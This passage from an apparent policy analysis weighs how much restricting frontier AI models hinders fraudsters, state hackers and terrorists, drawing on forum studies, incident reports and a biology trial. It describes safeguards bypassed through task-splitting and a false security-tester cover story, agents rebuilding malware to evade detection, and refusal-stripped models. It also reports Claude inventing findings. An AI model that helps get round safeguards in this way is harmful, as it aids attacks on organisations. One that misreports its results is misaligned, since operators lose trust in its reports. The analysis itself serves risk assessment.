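Early users of ChatGPT found jailbreaks easily. From late 2024, according to Hughes and colleagues, forum members complained that working jailbreaks had become hard to find and usually lasted a few days to a week. Many considered DeepSeek more permissive than American models. Others turned to downloaded models, on which a jailbreak keeps working because no company updates the safeguards. They found these models slower and less capable, and running them required expensive hardware.

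Hughes and colleagues, who had expected to be critical of AI companies, call this finding possibly counterintuitive. They conclude that safeguards add enough cost and trouble to keep beginners from misusing AI on a large scale, though a determined person can get around them.

The cost matters most where profits are small. Suppose a steady supply of working jailbreaks costs $100 a week in money or time. Many people running a scheme that earns $300 a week would give up rather than lose a third of their income, while a gang earning $100,000 a week would hardly notice the expense.

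Fake sexual images offer a rough comparison. Before 2026, people who wanted them often paid a per-image price to someone who could get around a model's limits. In early 2026 xAI's Grok, which was built into the social network X, produced such images for ordinary users with few restrictions, and the resulting abuse led to calls to ban X. Specialists already had the technology, but now anyone could use it without effort. Hughes and colleagues suggest tracking the price of these images to measure how well safeguards work, since a better safeguard should make them more expensive.

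The evidence for hacking is less direct because it consists of complaints on forums. There is no comparison group of beginners who had unrestricted access, and many of those who complained might have failed anyway. The evidence also concerns safeguards on models that the public can use, rather than withholding a frontier model altogether. And these safeguards slow beginners down only while downloadable models remain worse, since a beginner who can run a good model at home doesn't need to find a new jailbreak each week.

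### What changed in 2026

From January 2026, forum members took up Claude for programming in large numbers, at about the same time as the legitimate software industry. Hughes and colleagues extended their search to 10 July 2026, which brought the total to 175,290 threads, and read 575 of them. Criminals used Claude overwhelmingly for ordinary code, such as the websites and programs any business needs. Beginners still complained that they couldn't get anything useful out of it. More people reported that their projects had become too tangled to maintain, and many finished a program but found that nobody would pay for it.

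AI help had become a normal part of the work, but it had not made most people richer. Prices for software services fell, and some members described taking low-paid manual jobs to supplement their income from fraud. Fraudsters also began selling other criminals fake access to Claude. Members who used agents mostly had them do routine administration and run fake accounts.

This later sample is less reliable than the first. An AI classifier picked 548 of its threads, at least 95% of the sample, using a method that favours long discussions of AI programming. Hughes and colleagues had warned that such threads alone give a misleading picture of what forum members do. The bias should have made success with AI look more common than it was, which makes the shortage of success stories more convincing. But the classifier could also have missed new uses that it was not looking for.

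Ordinary programming help is hard to restrict for the same reason as help with phishing emails. A request to build a payment page looks the same whether the shop is real or fake.

### Reported losses and AI-run break-ins

In 2025 the FBI received more than 22,000 complaints of fraud involving AI, with reported losses of more than $893 million, according to figures that Sundriyal and colleagues cite. That is about $40,000 per complaint, and roughly 5% of the $16.6 billion in losses reported for all cyber-enabled crime in 2024. The true figure could be much higher or lower, because many victims never complain and those who do often can't tell whether a person or a model wrote the messages. The total also doesn't show how much victims would have lost to the same fraudsters without AI, which is what marginal risk depends on.

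The FBI's numbers fit the forum studies, since both point to fraud. The break-ins that security researchers reported in autumn 2026 are harder to reconcile with those studies. Reuters' *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars* (2026) describes a Chinese-speaking hacker who broke into the websites of more than 100 companies by having AI agents do almost all of the work. Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, had found about two dozen criminals using Cairn, a free program for coordinating AI agents, and could watch them because they had accidentally left it exposed to the internet.

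The hacker gave the agents fewer than 100 Chinese characters of instructions. According to Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), a fuller version of the same story, the agents tried more than 1,200 sites from 25 September and typically took about 23 hours per success. The campaign used about $5,000 worth of DeepSeek and Claude Code (Anthropic's programming agent), or about $50 per break-in. When the agents found no weakness in one company's main application, they searched for related systems, found an exposed control panel and got it to run their commands. Their work impressed Fagerland, who has almost thirty years of experience.

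This is stronger evidence than a security company's word alone because Reuters independently identified the victims from the hacker's records, and several confirmed an incident. How much harm they suffered is less clear. The farm equipment maker Deere saw no sign that anyone had reached sensitive information, and the appliance company SharkNinja said the affected site held only product support pages. Reuters could not establish how much data the hacker took. Breaking into a company's website also doesn't necessarily give a hacker control of its internal network.

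Another of the hackers Fagerland watched did steal a large number of credit card details. Claims Journal also reports that the Israeli firm Gambit Security linked AI agents to break-ins at 25 companies and the theft of at least 600,000 card records, and found Russian-speaking extortionists using the programming tool Cursor against seven organisations. In *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026), Jessica Ji of Georgetown University says that autonomous attacks are becoming more common because models have become better at programming and using other software. OALABS Research's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* describes an attacker who ran most of an operation through Claude Code. VPN Central's *Hackers Used Claude and Codex Agents in Real-World Exploitation* recalls an earlier case, reported by Anthropic, in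 which a data-extortion operation against at least 17 organisations misused the same tool.

A campaign from May 2026 went much worse for the attacker. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, recovered the files of a Chinese-speaking hacker who had set DeepSeek to choose targets, download exploits and attack without supervision. The agent compromised none of its targets, though the hacker stole data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 other systems by hand. The agent also exposed his entire working directory to the internet, which is how Unit 42 found him.

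Unit 42 nevertheless says that the campaign confirms "a functional, end-to-end autonomous offensive capability", and it recommends Palo Alto products in the same report. The agent did pick sensible targets and change plans when an exploit failed, but its attacks failed because the systems it found required a login or lacked a particular setting. It could well have succeeded against weaker targets, as the agents in Fagerland's case later did.

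### Why the forums and the incidents disagree

The sources disagree partly because they cover different periods. Dupont and colleagues' threads end in July 2025 and the Dread data in January 2026. Even the latest sample that Hughes and colleagues read stops eleven weeks before the campaign against 1,200 websites began. Agents may have become good enough in between. If so, the forum studies were right about their own period but are a poor guide to the next one, as we would expect from the five-stage example.

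A forum study shows what a typical member does, while an incident report may describe one exceptional person. If a single hacker can use AI to break into 100 companies, AI can do a lot of harm even when 99 out of 100 criminals get nothing from it. But a striking case is not necessarily the start of a trend. Security companies have a commercial reason to present it as one, and they publish attackers' successes more readily than the many failed attempts.

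Both kinds of evidence miss the most careful criminals. Professional gangs often recruit and talk in private, so the forum studies include little about them. Fagerland and Unit 42 found hackers because the hackers, or their agents, had left files and programs exposed, which a disciplined gang would try to avoid. Nobody can tell from this evidence whether such gangs use AI more or better than amateurs do.

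The Chinese-speaking hacker's level of skill is also unknown. The short instructions specified preferred methods of attack, which suggests some knowledge of the subject. If a complete beginner could get the same results with the same instructions, the break-in stage would no longer stop unskilled criminals. The forum evidence up to July gives no sign that many of them could get past it.

### The criminal uses that restriction could affect

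Restricting frontier models would do little to prevent most fraud. Older models write persuasive emails and romantic messages well enough, and the harder parts are finding victims and laundering money. In the earlier formula, the success rate with the best substitute is nearly the same as with the frontier model.

It is less certain that cheaper models suffice for mass break-ins, because the hacker's agents used both DeepSeek, whose maker usually publishes its models' weights, and Claude Code. *ИИ-агенты атаковали 1200 сайтов в четырёх странах и взломали более 100 компаний* (Antipov, 2026) identifies the DeepSeek model as V4.1 Flash, a name that suggests a light, cheap version. If that model could have done most of the work alone, banning the hacker from Claude would have made little difference.

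A much worse model might still be good enough for someone who attacks sites at random, because they can make up for a lower success rate by trying more sites. The campaign cost about $4 per site and succeeded at about one in twelve, so each break-in cost about $50. A model half as successful would raise that to about $100, and one a tenth as successful would raise it to about $500, which would still be profitable if an average break-in brought in $1,000. Restriction would stop this business only if break-ins with the weaker model cost more than they earned, or if the attacker ran out of sites to try. It could still reduce the number of victims when an attacker has a fixed budget.

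| Criminal use | Best substitute | Likely effect of restricting frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Scam messages, spam and fake accounts | Older commercial and open-weight models | Very small |
| Fake sexual images | Open image models and paid specialists | Small, though safeguards on popular products keep casual users out |
| Ordinary programming for criminal businesses | Slightly older programming models | Small, and refusals would mostly hit honest users |
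| Hacking by beginners | Ready-made scripts | Small so far, but larger if frontier agents can run a whole attack and cheap ones can't |
| Mass break-ins at poorly defended sites | Cheap agents such as those running on DeepSeek | Higher cost per break-in, perhaps fewer victims |
| Intrusions into a chosen, well-defended target | Skilled staff and exploits they can buy | Possibly large for gangs that lack a working exploit |
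| Money laundering | Existing networks of people | Almost none |

Restricting frontier models could help most when criminals attack a well-defended target. A gang trying to break into a particular bank can't make up for a weak model by switching to an easier target, and a frontier model could solve the hardest stage of the attack by finding a previously unknown flaw. However, the evidence of criminal use is weakest for these attacks. Most documented cases of AI use in skilled intrusions, including those in Google's threat reports, involve states.

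## How state cyber programmes use AI

The fullest account of a government using AI to spy is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that a group it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state was using its model, Claude, to attack about 30 organisations. The targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Claude did most of the work, and Anthropic says a handful of the attacks succeeded.

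### The 2025 campaign

The group had built a scaffold around Claude Code. A person entered a target, and the scaffold split the attack into small technical jobs, such as scanning a network or testing a password, and gave them to separate copies of Claude. Each job looked legitimate on its own. The operators also told Claude that they worked for a security company and were testing a client's defences. This got past the model's safeguards, but the sustained activity eventually triggered Anthropic's detection systems. Anthropic spent ten days tracing the operation and banned accounts as it found them.

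Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, it spent 1 to 4 hours finding a flaw, writing an exploit and breaking in, while a person spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. In another, it spent 2 to 6 hours copying and sorting a database, and a person spent 5 to 20 minutes deciding what to steal. The estimate covers only tactical work, so it leaves out a lot of what people did, including building the scaffold and choosing 30 worthwhile targets. Anthropic also found signs that the group handed its access to other teams for longer operations, which a lone hacker could not do.

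The group mostly used free hacking tools that security testers use every day, such as network scanners and password crackers, and wrote its own code to connect them to Claude. Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting passwords that did not work or presenting public information as a secret discovery. The operators had to check its results, and people who could not recognise a false one would have wasted much more time.

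Maschmeyer (2026), in *The AI Revolution in Cyber Conflict*, writes that some security researchers distrusted the report. They found it odd that Anthropic had published none of the technical traces that would let others recognise the group, and there was even a suggestion that the story was made up. Kevin Beaumont, a veteran security researcher, thought the campaign's practical impact should be close to zero because existing defences detect free hacking tools. Maschmeyer adds that a company selling an AI model has an interest in making it look powerful.

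The missing traces are a weakness because outsiders could not check the account, though Anthropic's later reports include them. Beaumont's objection is less convincing, because free tools did get the group into a handful of organisations if the report is accurate. Whether a handful out of 30 is a poor result is also hard to judge without knowing how often similar teams succeed by hand. For an intelligence service, access to one important ministry could justify the whole campaign.

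A freely available model might not have done as well at the time. Open-weight models such as DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2 already existed, and the group could have run them privately, but it chose Claude even though an American company could see every instruction. It most likely did so because Claude was better at long sequences of technical work, though Claude may simply have been more convenient. By autumn 2026 Claude was a less obvious choice, since criminals were breaking into websites with a free scaffold and agents that ran partly on DeepSeek.

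### Russian and Chinese operations in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The most extensive was a Russian espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Anthropic says its attribution is consistent with public reports linking the attacker to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian hacking group.

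The attackers in this campaign got in mainly through phishing that abuses a real Microsoft sign-in page. They request a login code and persuade the victim to enter it, which gives them access to the victim's email. They used AI to research targets, set up the websites and servers, send the emails and watch for successes. They stole mail from at least eight organisations and took a complete development kit for a drone's vision system. They also broke into at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi so they could send malicious software to guests connected with Ukraine.

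AI also helped the group keep its malware hidden. Agents tested the malware against security products and, if any detected it, altered and rebuilt it until none did. Previously, a new detection rule could force attackers to spend days or weeks on replacements. Human operators still made each targeting decision and adjusted the automated routines. They also had their own attack tools, including an iPhone exploit chain, which few criminals have.

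A Chinese-speaking group in Changsha concentrated on finding new software flaws. At least two of its members were undergraduates, one of whom had been an intern at a Chinese security company. The group's AI agents took apart the software of network devices, guessed where it might be vulnerable, wrote exploits and tested them on copies in the group's own laboratory. In a single month, one such routine produced more than a dozen possible zero-days, which are flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about and so has not fixed.

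This may not have been a government programme. The group watched foreign governments and collected material of interest to Chinese intelligence, but it focused its hands-on break-ins on victims inside China, where a service that spies abroad would have little reason to look. The members may have been contractors, or students trying to build a reputation. Either way, a small team did work that once needed many specialists.

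All of the hacking in Anthropic's report involved Claude Haiku, Sonnet or Opus, which anyone could buy, and none involved Fable or the restricted Mythos models. This could mean that restriction and safeguards kept attackers away from the strongest models, or that attackers did not need them. There is some evidence that attackers wanted stronger models, because one Russian-speaking criminal group tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model and failed each time. But the espionage campaigns achieved a lot without one. The report is therefore better evidence about banning accounts on ordinary commercial models than about withholding a frontier model.

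### Google's reports from autumn 2026

Google can see attacks that involve other companies' models, partly because its Mandiant division investigates break-ins for the victims. The September edition of the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), a quarterly report from the Google Threat Intelligence Group, describes attackers shifting from asking chatbots for help to using agents at several stages of an attack.

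A skilled group can avoid restrictions on frontier models by running an open model instead. A group that Google calls UNC6508 has targeted American academic, medical and military research institutions in line with Chinese interests. Gizmodo's *Silicon Valley’s AI Agent Push Has Been Paying Off—for Cybercriminals* reports that the group ran an open model inside its victims' cloud accounts. The victims supplied the computing power, and no AI company had a record of the group's requests. Another China-linked group tried to build an agent that could study a target and decide what to do next, but CyberInsider reports that it did not succeed.

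Criminals in the same report were at least as advanced. One broke into an organisation's cloud account, built a set of AI agents there and launched a campaign that collected thousands of other people's passwords and access keys, all in less than six hours. CyberInsider notes that the attack used old methods and was new only in its speed. As of September, Google had not yet seen attackers fully automate the process from discovering a zero-day to using it.

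The November edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a system that Google found on an exposed server and calls exploit_agent. When a software company releases a patch, the system compares the old and new code, works out which flaw the patch fixes, writes an exploit and uses it against sites that have not installed the patch (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). It combines frontier models with models that the operators run themselves.

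The September and November findings do not conflict, because exploit_agent looks for flaws that have already been patched. This is easier than finding a zero-day, since the patch shows where to look. Google also has not linked the system to any government. The operators left comments in Russian and mostly targeted French media, entertainment and education websites. One of their scripts removed rival hackers' back doors from hacked sites. This activity looks more like crime than espionage, though it does not rule out a state.

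Google also found attackers using free scaffolds against more sensitive targets. An attack on an American aerospace organisation used Cairn, the program behind the break-ins at more than 100 companies. Someone used a similar program, PentAGI, to scan organisations across Asia. A China-linked group was building its own automated attack system, probably for espionage.

### The August 2026 attack on Taiwan

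On 13 August 2026, Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs confirmed an autonomous AI attack on government bodies in Asia, according to *The Agentic AI threat cluster* by the security company Tenable. Tenable considers it the most prominent of seven incidents since November 2025 in which AI systems took part in attacks or escaped their containment.

Tenable also says that the Taiwan campaign used the same framework as the hacker in Unit 42's investigation whose agent failed to break into anything. Deepwatch's *Active Exploitation, AI-Orchestrated Attacks, RCE, Session Hijacking* describes that framework, Hermes Agent, as open source, so the Taiwan attacker did not need a secret government framework. The shared software does not identify the attacker either, since anyone can download it.

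Confirmation from the victim's government is stronger evidence than a security company's claim, but it mainly establishes that an attack happened. The government may not know how much of the work an agent did or which model it used. Security Arsenal's *China-Linked AI Agent Campaign Hits Government Targets in Asia* (2026) reports a separate finding by the security company Hunt.io that Chinese-speaking attackers used commercial AI models against Indonesia's foreign ministry and the archives of the Kuomintang, a Taiwanese political party. The two accounts may or may not describe the same attackers.

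### Stolen passwords and known flaws

Most of these attacks began in familiar ways. In *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026), John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat group, says attackers "are still going after known, unfixed issues", only faster and on a larger scale. Anthropic lists stolen passwords, unpatched network devices, exposed services and phishing, and says none of its cases relied on an entirely new technique. Some of the flaws were new, such as one in WordPress that a hacktivist used to take over at least four websites, but they were of a familiar kind.

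Attackers can do a lot of damage with known flaws. Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (2026) reports that in an August 2026 campaign against users of PaperCut, a program for managing printers, attackers used language models to test known vulnerabilities and compile lists of targets, then attacked hundreds of organisations.

A model that can discover unknown flaws adds little to an attack that starts with a stolen password, so a commodity model is probably good enough. The case is less clear for known flaws, because attackers have to turn them into working exploits before victims install the fix. After the makers of PHP, a programming language used by many websites, fixed two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Otto reports that most did not work and that AI had probably written them. A better model could have made more of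 them work. Mythos Preview had a large lead in turning known flaws into working exploits in Anthropic's Firefox test, so restriction may matter most in the days after a fix comes out.

Attackers are also exploiting more zero-days. Google counted 22 in August 2026, up from about 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. AI is a plausible cause, but a single month is not much evidence, and some of the increase could come from defenders noticing more attacks. Even a small number of zero-days matters a great deal to spies, because a carefully run organisation may leave few other ways in.

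### Whether automation helps against strong defences

Lennart Maschmeyer, a political scientist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argues on the website Lawfare that AI helps attackers least when the target is well defended. He distinguishes efficiency (how much an attacker can do with a given amount of time and staff) from effectiveness (how reliably an attack gets in, stays hidden and achieves its purpose). He accepts that AI makes attackers more efficient but sees little evidence that it makes capable ones more effective.

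Maschmeyer expects AI to help defenders more than attackers, a difference he calls the "Automation Gap". Language models are good at recognising and reproducing patterns, which helps defenders detect attacks, but he thinks they struggle to produce anything original or cunning, which attackers need for deception. He divides an attack into finding a flaw, writing an exploit, manipulating the system and producing the intended effect, and expects AI to help less at each successive step. Large organisations also have more data for their detection systems, so the defender's advantage should grow with the value of the target.

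Maschmeyer discusses a case in which a small group of hacktivists used Claude and ChatGPT to steal 150 gigabytes of data from the Mexican government. The security company that found the theft said AI gave individuals the power of a nation-state. Maschmeyer replies that the hackers had to guide the models through more than 1,000 prompts, and that another group had taken over 15 times as much data from the same government a month earlier with ordinary human hackers. The amount of data is a crude measure of how difficult a theft was, but the comparison shows that hackers didn't need AI to steal from this government.

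His article appeared on 8 April 2026, the day after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Later cases support his prediction that the largest gains would come against weak targets. The hacktivist who attacked WordPress sites worked alone and got into at least 14 of 42 organisations, mostly connected with European politics, while the Chinese state group in 2025 got into only a handful of its 30 targets. The hacktivist probably had easier targets rather than more skill. In another of Anthropic's cases, criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies in about 34 hours, with agents doing nearly all the work.

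His claim about exploits has held up much less well. He calls the limits of language models intrinsic, but Mythos Preview is a language model and writes exploits well. Even with weaker models, the Changsha group had found new flaws in a major security product. But it did not demonstrate using those flaws against a well-defended target, and its own break-ins relied on weak passwords and exposed control panels.

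The evidence on whether automation makes attacks easier to detect is mixed. Google says that autonomous tools often leave traces that defenders can recognise, which fits Maschmeyer's argument. But automation made the Russian group's malware harder to detect. Rebuilding a program until no security product flags it mostly takes repetition, which agents can do all day. Evading a human investigator who is already suspicious is a different task, and none of these cases shows an agent doing it well.

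Efficiency can also make up for lower effectiveness. Suppose a team has time to attack 10 organisations by hand and succeeds 20% of the time, so it gets into two. If AI lets the team attack 30 but lowers its success rate to 15%, it gets into four or five. A service that wants information on Ukrainian drones from any of several dozen suppliers would accept that trade-off, but one that needs to enter a particular defence ministry would not, because its chance of success falls from 20% to 15%. Maschmeyer's argument is strongest for operations against a specific target.

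His forecast also depends on defenders patching flaws in time, but so far AI has sped up finding flaws more than patching them. Even a large and valuable organisation is poorly defended against exploit_agent if its mail server is unpatched.

### What denial costs a strong state

Nobody reran any of these operations with a weaker model, so the third column below contains estimates.

| Operation | Model | Would a freely available model have been enough? | What people supplied |
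|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese state group, 2025 | Claude | Perhaps not in 2025; probably by late 2026 against similar targets | The scaffold, the targets, approval of each major step, checking, and teams to use the access |
| Russian espionage group, 2026 | Claude Haiku, Sonnet or Opus | Probably for phishing and sorting mail; less clear for rebuilding malicious software | Targets and a collection of custom attack tools |
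| Changsha group, 2026 | Claude Haiku, Sonnet or Opus | Uncertain, because finding new flaws rewards a stronger model | Security training, a laboratory and a record of earlier findings |
| UNC6508, 2026 | An open model | Yes, for what it did with the model | Access to the victims' cloud accounts |
| exploit_agent, 2026 (no known state link) | Frontier and locally run models together | Uncertain, because it used both | The system itself and tools for use after a break-in |
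| Unit 42's hacker, 2026 (no known state link) | DeepSeek | Not for breaking in, since the agent failed | Successful attacks by hand |

OODA Loop's *Chinese-Speaking Threat Actor Harnesses AI Models for Autonomous Cyberattacks* reports that the last hacker had also set up four other Chinese models, Qwen, GLM, Kimi and MiniMax, and had done little more than test the American programming tools Claude Code and Codex. Losing access to American models would hardly affect an attacker like him.

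Some people infer from such cases that denying strong states access to frontier models does little to hinder them. These states have skilled staff, money to buy exploits and, in China's case, capable domestic models, which Chinese firms have improved partly by copying American ones. They can also get access by stealing a login or placing someone inside an approved organisation.

Restricting frontier models could matter more for a strong state service than for a weak group, because a service that already does everything else well can turn a slightly better model into many more successful operations. For example, suppose a frontier model raises the chance of breaking into a network from 50% with the best substitute to 80%, and the attack must also succeed at four other stages. A strong service with a 90% chance at each of those four would raise its overall success rate from 33% to 52%, while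 a weak group with a 30% chance at each would go from 0.4% to 0.6%. The better model therefore adds about 80 times as many successes per attempt for the strong service. Even if that service got around the restriction nine times out of ten and the weak group never did, the restriction would still prevent about eight times as many successes per attempt by the strong service as by the weak group.

This calculation holds only if the frontier model improves on what the service already has. A service with a good stock of zero-days might succeed 80% of the time without the model, and denying it access would then achieve nothing. The effect of denying access therefore depends on whether leading states are short of anything the best models supply.

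The two state-linked groups that used Claude accepted the risk that an American company would read their instructions, identify their victims and warn those victims, as Anthropic did in the 2025 case. Professional spies would be unlikely to take that risk if an equally good model were available at home, but individual operators may just have used the tool they liked best. Anthropic's reports also make states look more dependent on American models than they are, because Anthropic sees only the groups that use Claude and misses intelligence services that run their own models on their own machines.

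Anthropic's own cases don't fully support its conclusion that AI has given criminals and states the same capabilities and that they now differ mainly in what they want. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* opened with the claim that AI had removed the states' advantage in skill. If that were true, there would be little reason to treat denying models to states as a separate question. But some of the most serious break-ins came from operations in which a person directed every step, and only the Russian group combined iPhone exploits, compromised hotel networks and days of study of a stolen drone system. Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, told Information Age that well-resourced states keep an edge in long, targeted operations.

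Organisation still matters, as Smeets and Slayton would expect, but software now provides part of it. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for hacking between March 2025 and March 2026 and found that the most dangerous users now stood out for how they coordinated agents and tools, rather than for their technical skill. Attackers can download software that does much of this coordination, such as Cairn, PentAGI or Hermes Agent. A team that knows which drone supplier to steal plans from, and how to use them, is much harder to obtain.

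Restricting frontier models probably does little lasting harm to China's cyber programme, which can use domestic models and has strong reasons to keep its most sensitive work on them. It probably harms Russia's more, because Russia has no AI developer close to the frontier and one of its espionage groups had built Claude into nearly every stage of its work. But Russia can download Chinese models too, so the setback would last only until those models are good enough for the same tasks.

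### Weaker states

Iran and North Korea have active hackers but cannot train a frontier model, so they must use somebody else's. iTnews' *State-sponsored threat actors abuse Gemini AI, Google says* reports that groups from Iran, North Korea, China and Russia misused Google's Gemini during 2025. One Iranian group used Gemini to move from publicly available hacking tools to custom malware, and in doing so revealed details of its own servers to Google.

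By September 2026 Iranian groups had gone further, building attack infrastructure, creating elaborate false identities and trying to get around corporate security systems, according to Ynetnews' *Google*, a news report on that month's tracker. They also used Gemini to choose camera angles, lighting and skin texture for fake pictures meant to deceive their targets. The November tracker reports that North Korean-linked hackers used AI to develop malicious software and break into computers.

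These reports show that weaker states use AI for more tasks than before, but they contain much less evidence about results. Better phishing and more convincing identities fit the earlier prediction that such states would do more espionage and little precise sabotage. The absence of AI-assisted sabotage is weak evidence for this prediction because few states attempt sabotage in any given year, with or without AI.

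The Changsha group's results are a reason to expect more cyber capability from weaker states. If a small team that included undergraduates could find more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month, a government with a few dozen trained engineers could attempt the same. A shortage of skilled staff would then limit that government less than before, and access to a good enough model would matter more.

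Restricting models that companies host could therefore hinder Iran or North Korea more than China. Such states have no model of their own, and they risk exposing their operations when they use an American one, as the Iranian group did. They can instead run an open-weight model on rented or stolen machines, as UNC6508 already does. How long restriction hinders them depends on how soon open-weight models match the Claude models that the Changsha group used at finding and exploiting new flaws.

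## Terrorist groups and biological weapons

Most terrorists attack with guns, vehicles and simple bombs, and a frontier model helps them little more than an older, cheaper one does. But a single successful biological attack could start an epidemic, and no cheap tool can yet do the laboratory work for a group that lacks the skill. Restricting frontier models may therefore be worthwhile even if such an attack is unlikely.

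### From a crashed helicopter to cheap drones

*Virtual Plotters. Drones. Weaponized AI?* (Gartenstein-Ross, Shear and Jones, 2019) studies how violent non-state actors, such as terrorist groups, militias and drug cartels, adopt consumer technology. It describes a four-stage adoption curve, which the history of armed drones illustrates.

| Stage | What happens | Example: drones |
|---|---|---|
| Early adoption | The group tries a new technology and mostly fails | In 1994 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to use a remote-controlled helicopter as a weapon and crashed it |
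| Iteration | Companies improve the product for ordinary customers, and the group improves with it | From 2005 to 2014, most plotters struggled with aircraft that had short range, carried little and were hard to steer |
| Breakthrough | The group's success rate rises sharply | Islamic State used cheap quadcopters in large numbers in Iraq |
| Competition | Companies and governments develop countermeasures | Manufacturers and armies found ways to block or shoot down drones |

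The breakthrough in drones came mainly from the consumer market. In 2011 a surveillance drone of the kind supplied to Libyan rebels cost at least $100,000. Two years later the Chinese company DJI released the Phantom, which cost under $2,000 and was ready to fly out of the box. Islamic State's buyers at first ordered parts to build drones, then switched to complete ones. In October 2016 one of the group's drones killed two Kurdish fighters, the first known success of this kind. An American general later recalled a day when some 70 drones nearly halted the Iraqi army's campaign.

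Islamic State also had a department for drones and kept records of each flight, so organisation mattered here as it did in Horowitz's study of suicide bombing. But the group did not need advanced military technology. It succeeded less than four years after the Phantom went on sale, whereas Aum had failed with far worse products and plenty of money.

Gartenstein-Ross and his co-authors don't treat the curve as a law. The Lebanese group Hezbollah flew drones over Israel as early as 2004 because Iran supplied them and trained its operators. The two main cases, drones and social media, both eventually worked for terrorists, so they can't show how often groups try a technology and give up.

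Other researchers also expect terrorists to use mature tools. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that they will rely overwhelmingly on commercial and open-source AI. Fishman (2026), in *AI and the New Blueprint of Terrorism*, adds that terrorists accept imprecise weapons and attack poorly protected targets, so a mediocre open model is good enough for many of their purposes. He recalls that in 2007 he and his colleagues wondered why al-Qaeda was ignoring social media, but by 2010 the group was using it seriously.

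Withholding a frontier model does little to hinder a group that would have waited for the consumer version anyway. The curve is less reassuring about later years, because consumer products will eventually have the abilities that only frontier models have now.

### What models tell people who ask

*Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?* (Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin, 2026) concludes that AI makes terrorists more efficient but gives them few new capabilities. It helps them write and translate propaganda and research targets, all of which they could already do. Terrorists rarely invent methods at the frontier of knowledge, and some have poor access to digital tools. In Chad, where terrorism is a severe threat, only 13% of people used the internet in 2025.

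In a pilot published in July 2026, Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that studies terrorists' use of technology, graded nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. Each request was a single message, with no second attempt after a refusal. About a third of the answers gave real help towards making a weapon or planning an attack, beyond what an ordinary web search would find. The models refused 57% of requests outright. For another 15%, they warned that the request was dangerous but answered anyway.

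The models refused about 80% of requests concerning explosives but complied with about two thirds of those on topics such as avoiding detection and planning operations. They also complied much more often when the user gave a respectable reason for a request (42%) than when the user openly declared a harmful purpose for the same request (17%).

Closed models were not consistently safer than open ones. Claude and Falcon3, an open model from Abu Dhabi, had the best results, and the Chinese model MiniMax was close behind. The clearest difference was between ordinary models and two open-weight models that third parties had modified to remove refusals, which complied with 89% and 100% of requests. Anyone can download such versions from the same sites as the originals.

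Tech Against Terrorism agrees with Glazzard and his co-authors that terrorists prefer cheap, simple and adaptable tools, but draws the opposite conclusion, since an open-weight model stripped of its refusals is all three. It is right about access, but its evidence on harm is weaker. Removing refusals can make a model worse at other tasks, and the largest models need more hardware than most individuals have, although someone could offer a stripped one as an online service. The pilot also graded written answers that nobody tried to carry out. Tech Against Terrorism has separately recorded more than 30 plots or attacks in which people used AI as an assistant, linked to more than 70 deaths, but the count doesn't show how many of those attackers would have failed without it.

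Restricting frontier models therefore prevents very little ordinary terrorism. Better safeguards on widely used models might prevent somewhat more, by keeping impulsive people from getting help in an app they already have.

### Skill and organisation in the laboratory

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a scholar of biological weapons, argues in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) that acquiring and sharing practical skill is a bigger obstacle than obtaining materials or written instructions. Living organisms behave unpredictably, and people learn to work with them through years of practice and from experienced colleagues. A programme also needs managers who let its specialists share what they learn. Secrecy makes this harder by keeping specialists apart, and it has hampered even well-funded state programmes.

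Aum Shinrikyo is the usual example. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the cult as having limited expertise, but it was unusually well equipped for a terrorist group. According to Gartenstein-Ross and colleagues, its wealth may have exceeded $1.5 billion, and its members included physicists, chemists and doctors from Japan's best universities. It ran its own hospital and a computer company. It produced sarin, a chemical weapon, for its attack on the Tokyo subway. It also tried several times to spread biological agents, but those attempts are not known to have killed anyone.

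Al-Qaeda, too, invested heavily in chemical, biological and radiological weapons in the 1990s and early 2000s, but Glazzard and colleagues note that it has never demonstrated a serious ability to use them. Fishman points out that a group must also store and distribute any weapons it makes.

If Aum failed because its scientists could not recognise their own mistakes, an AI model acting as a patient expert adviser might have made the cult much more dangerous. It would have helped less if the cause was clumsy technique or leaders who ignored bad news. The historical record doesn't show which explanation is right, but an experiment can at least test how much a model helps beginners with laboratory work.

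### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such experiment. The researchers gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, up to 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory between June and August 2025. A random half could use the internet but no AI. The rest could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off.

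The participants worked alone on five tasks that together resembled the steps of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They used a harmless virus and received safety training but no instruction in the techniques. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), and the difference was not significant.

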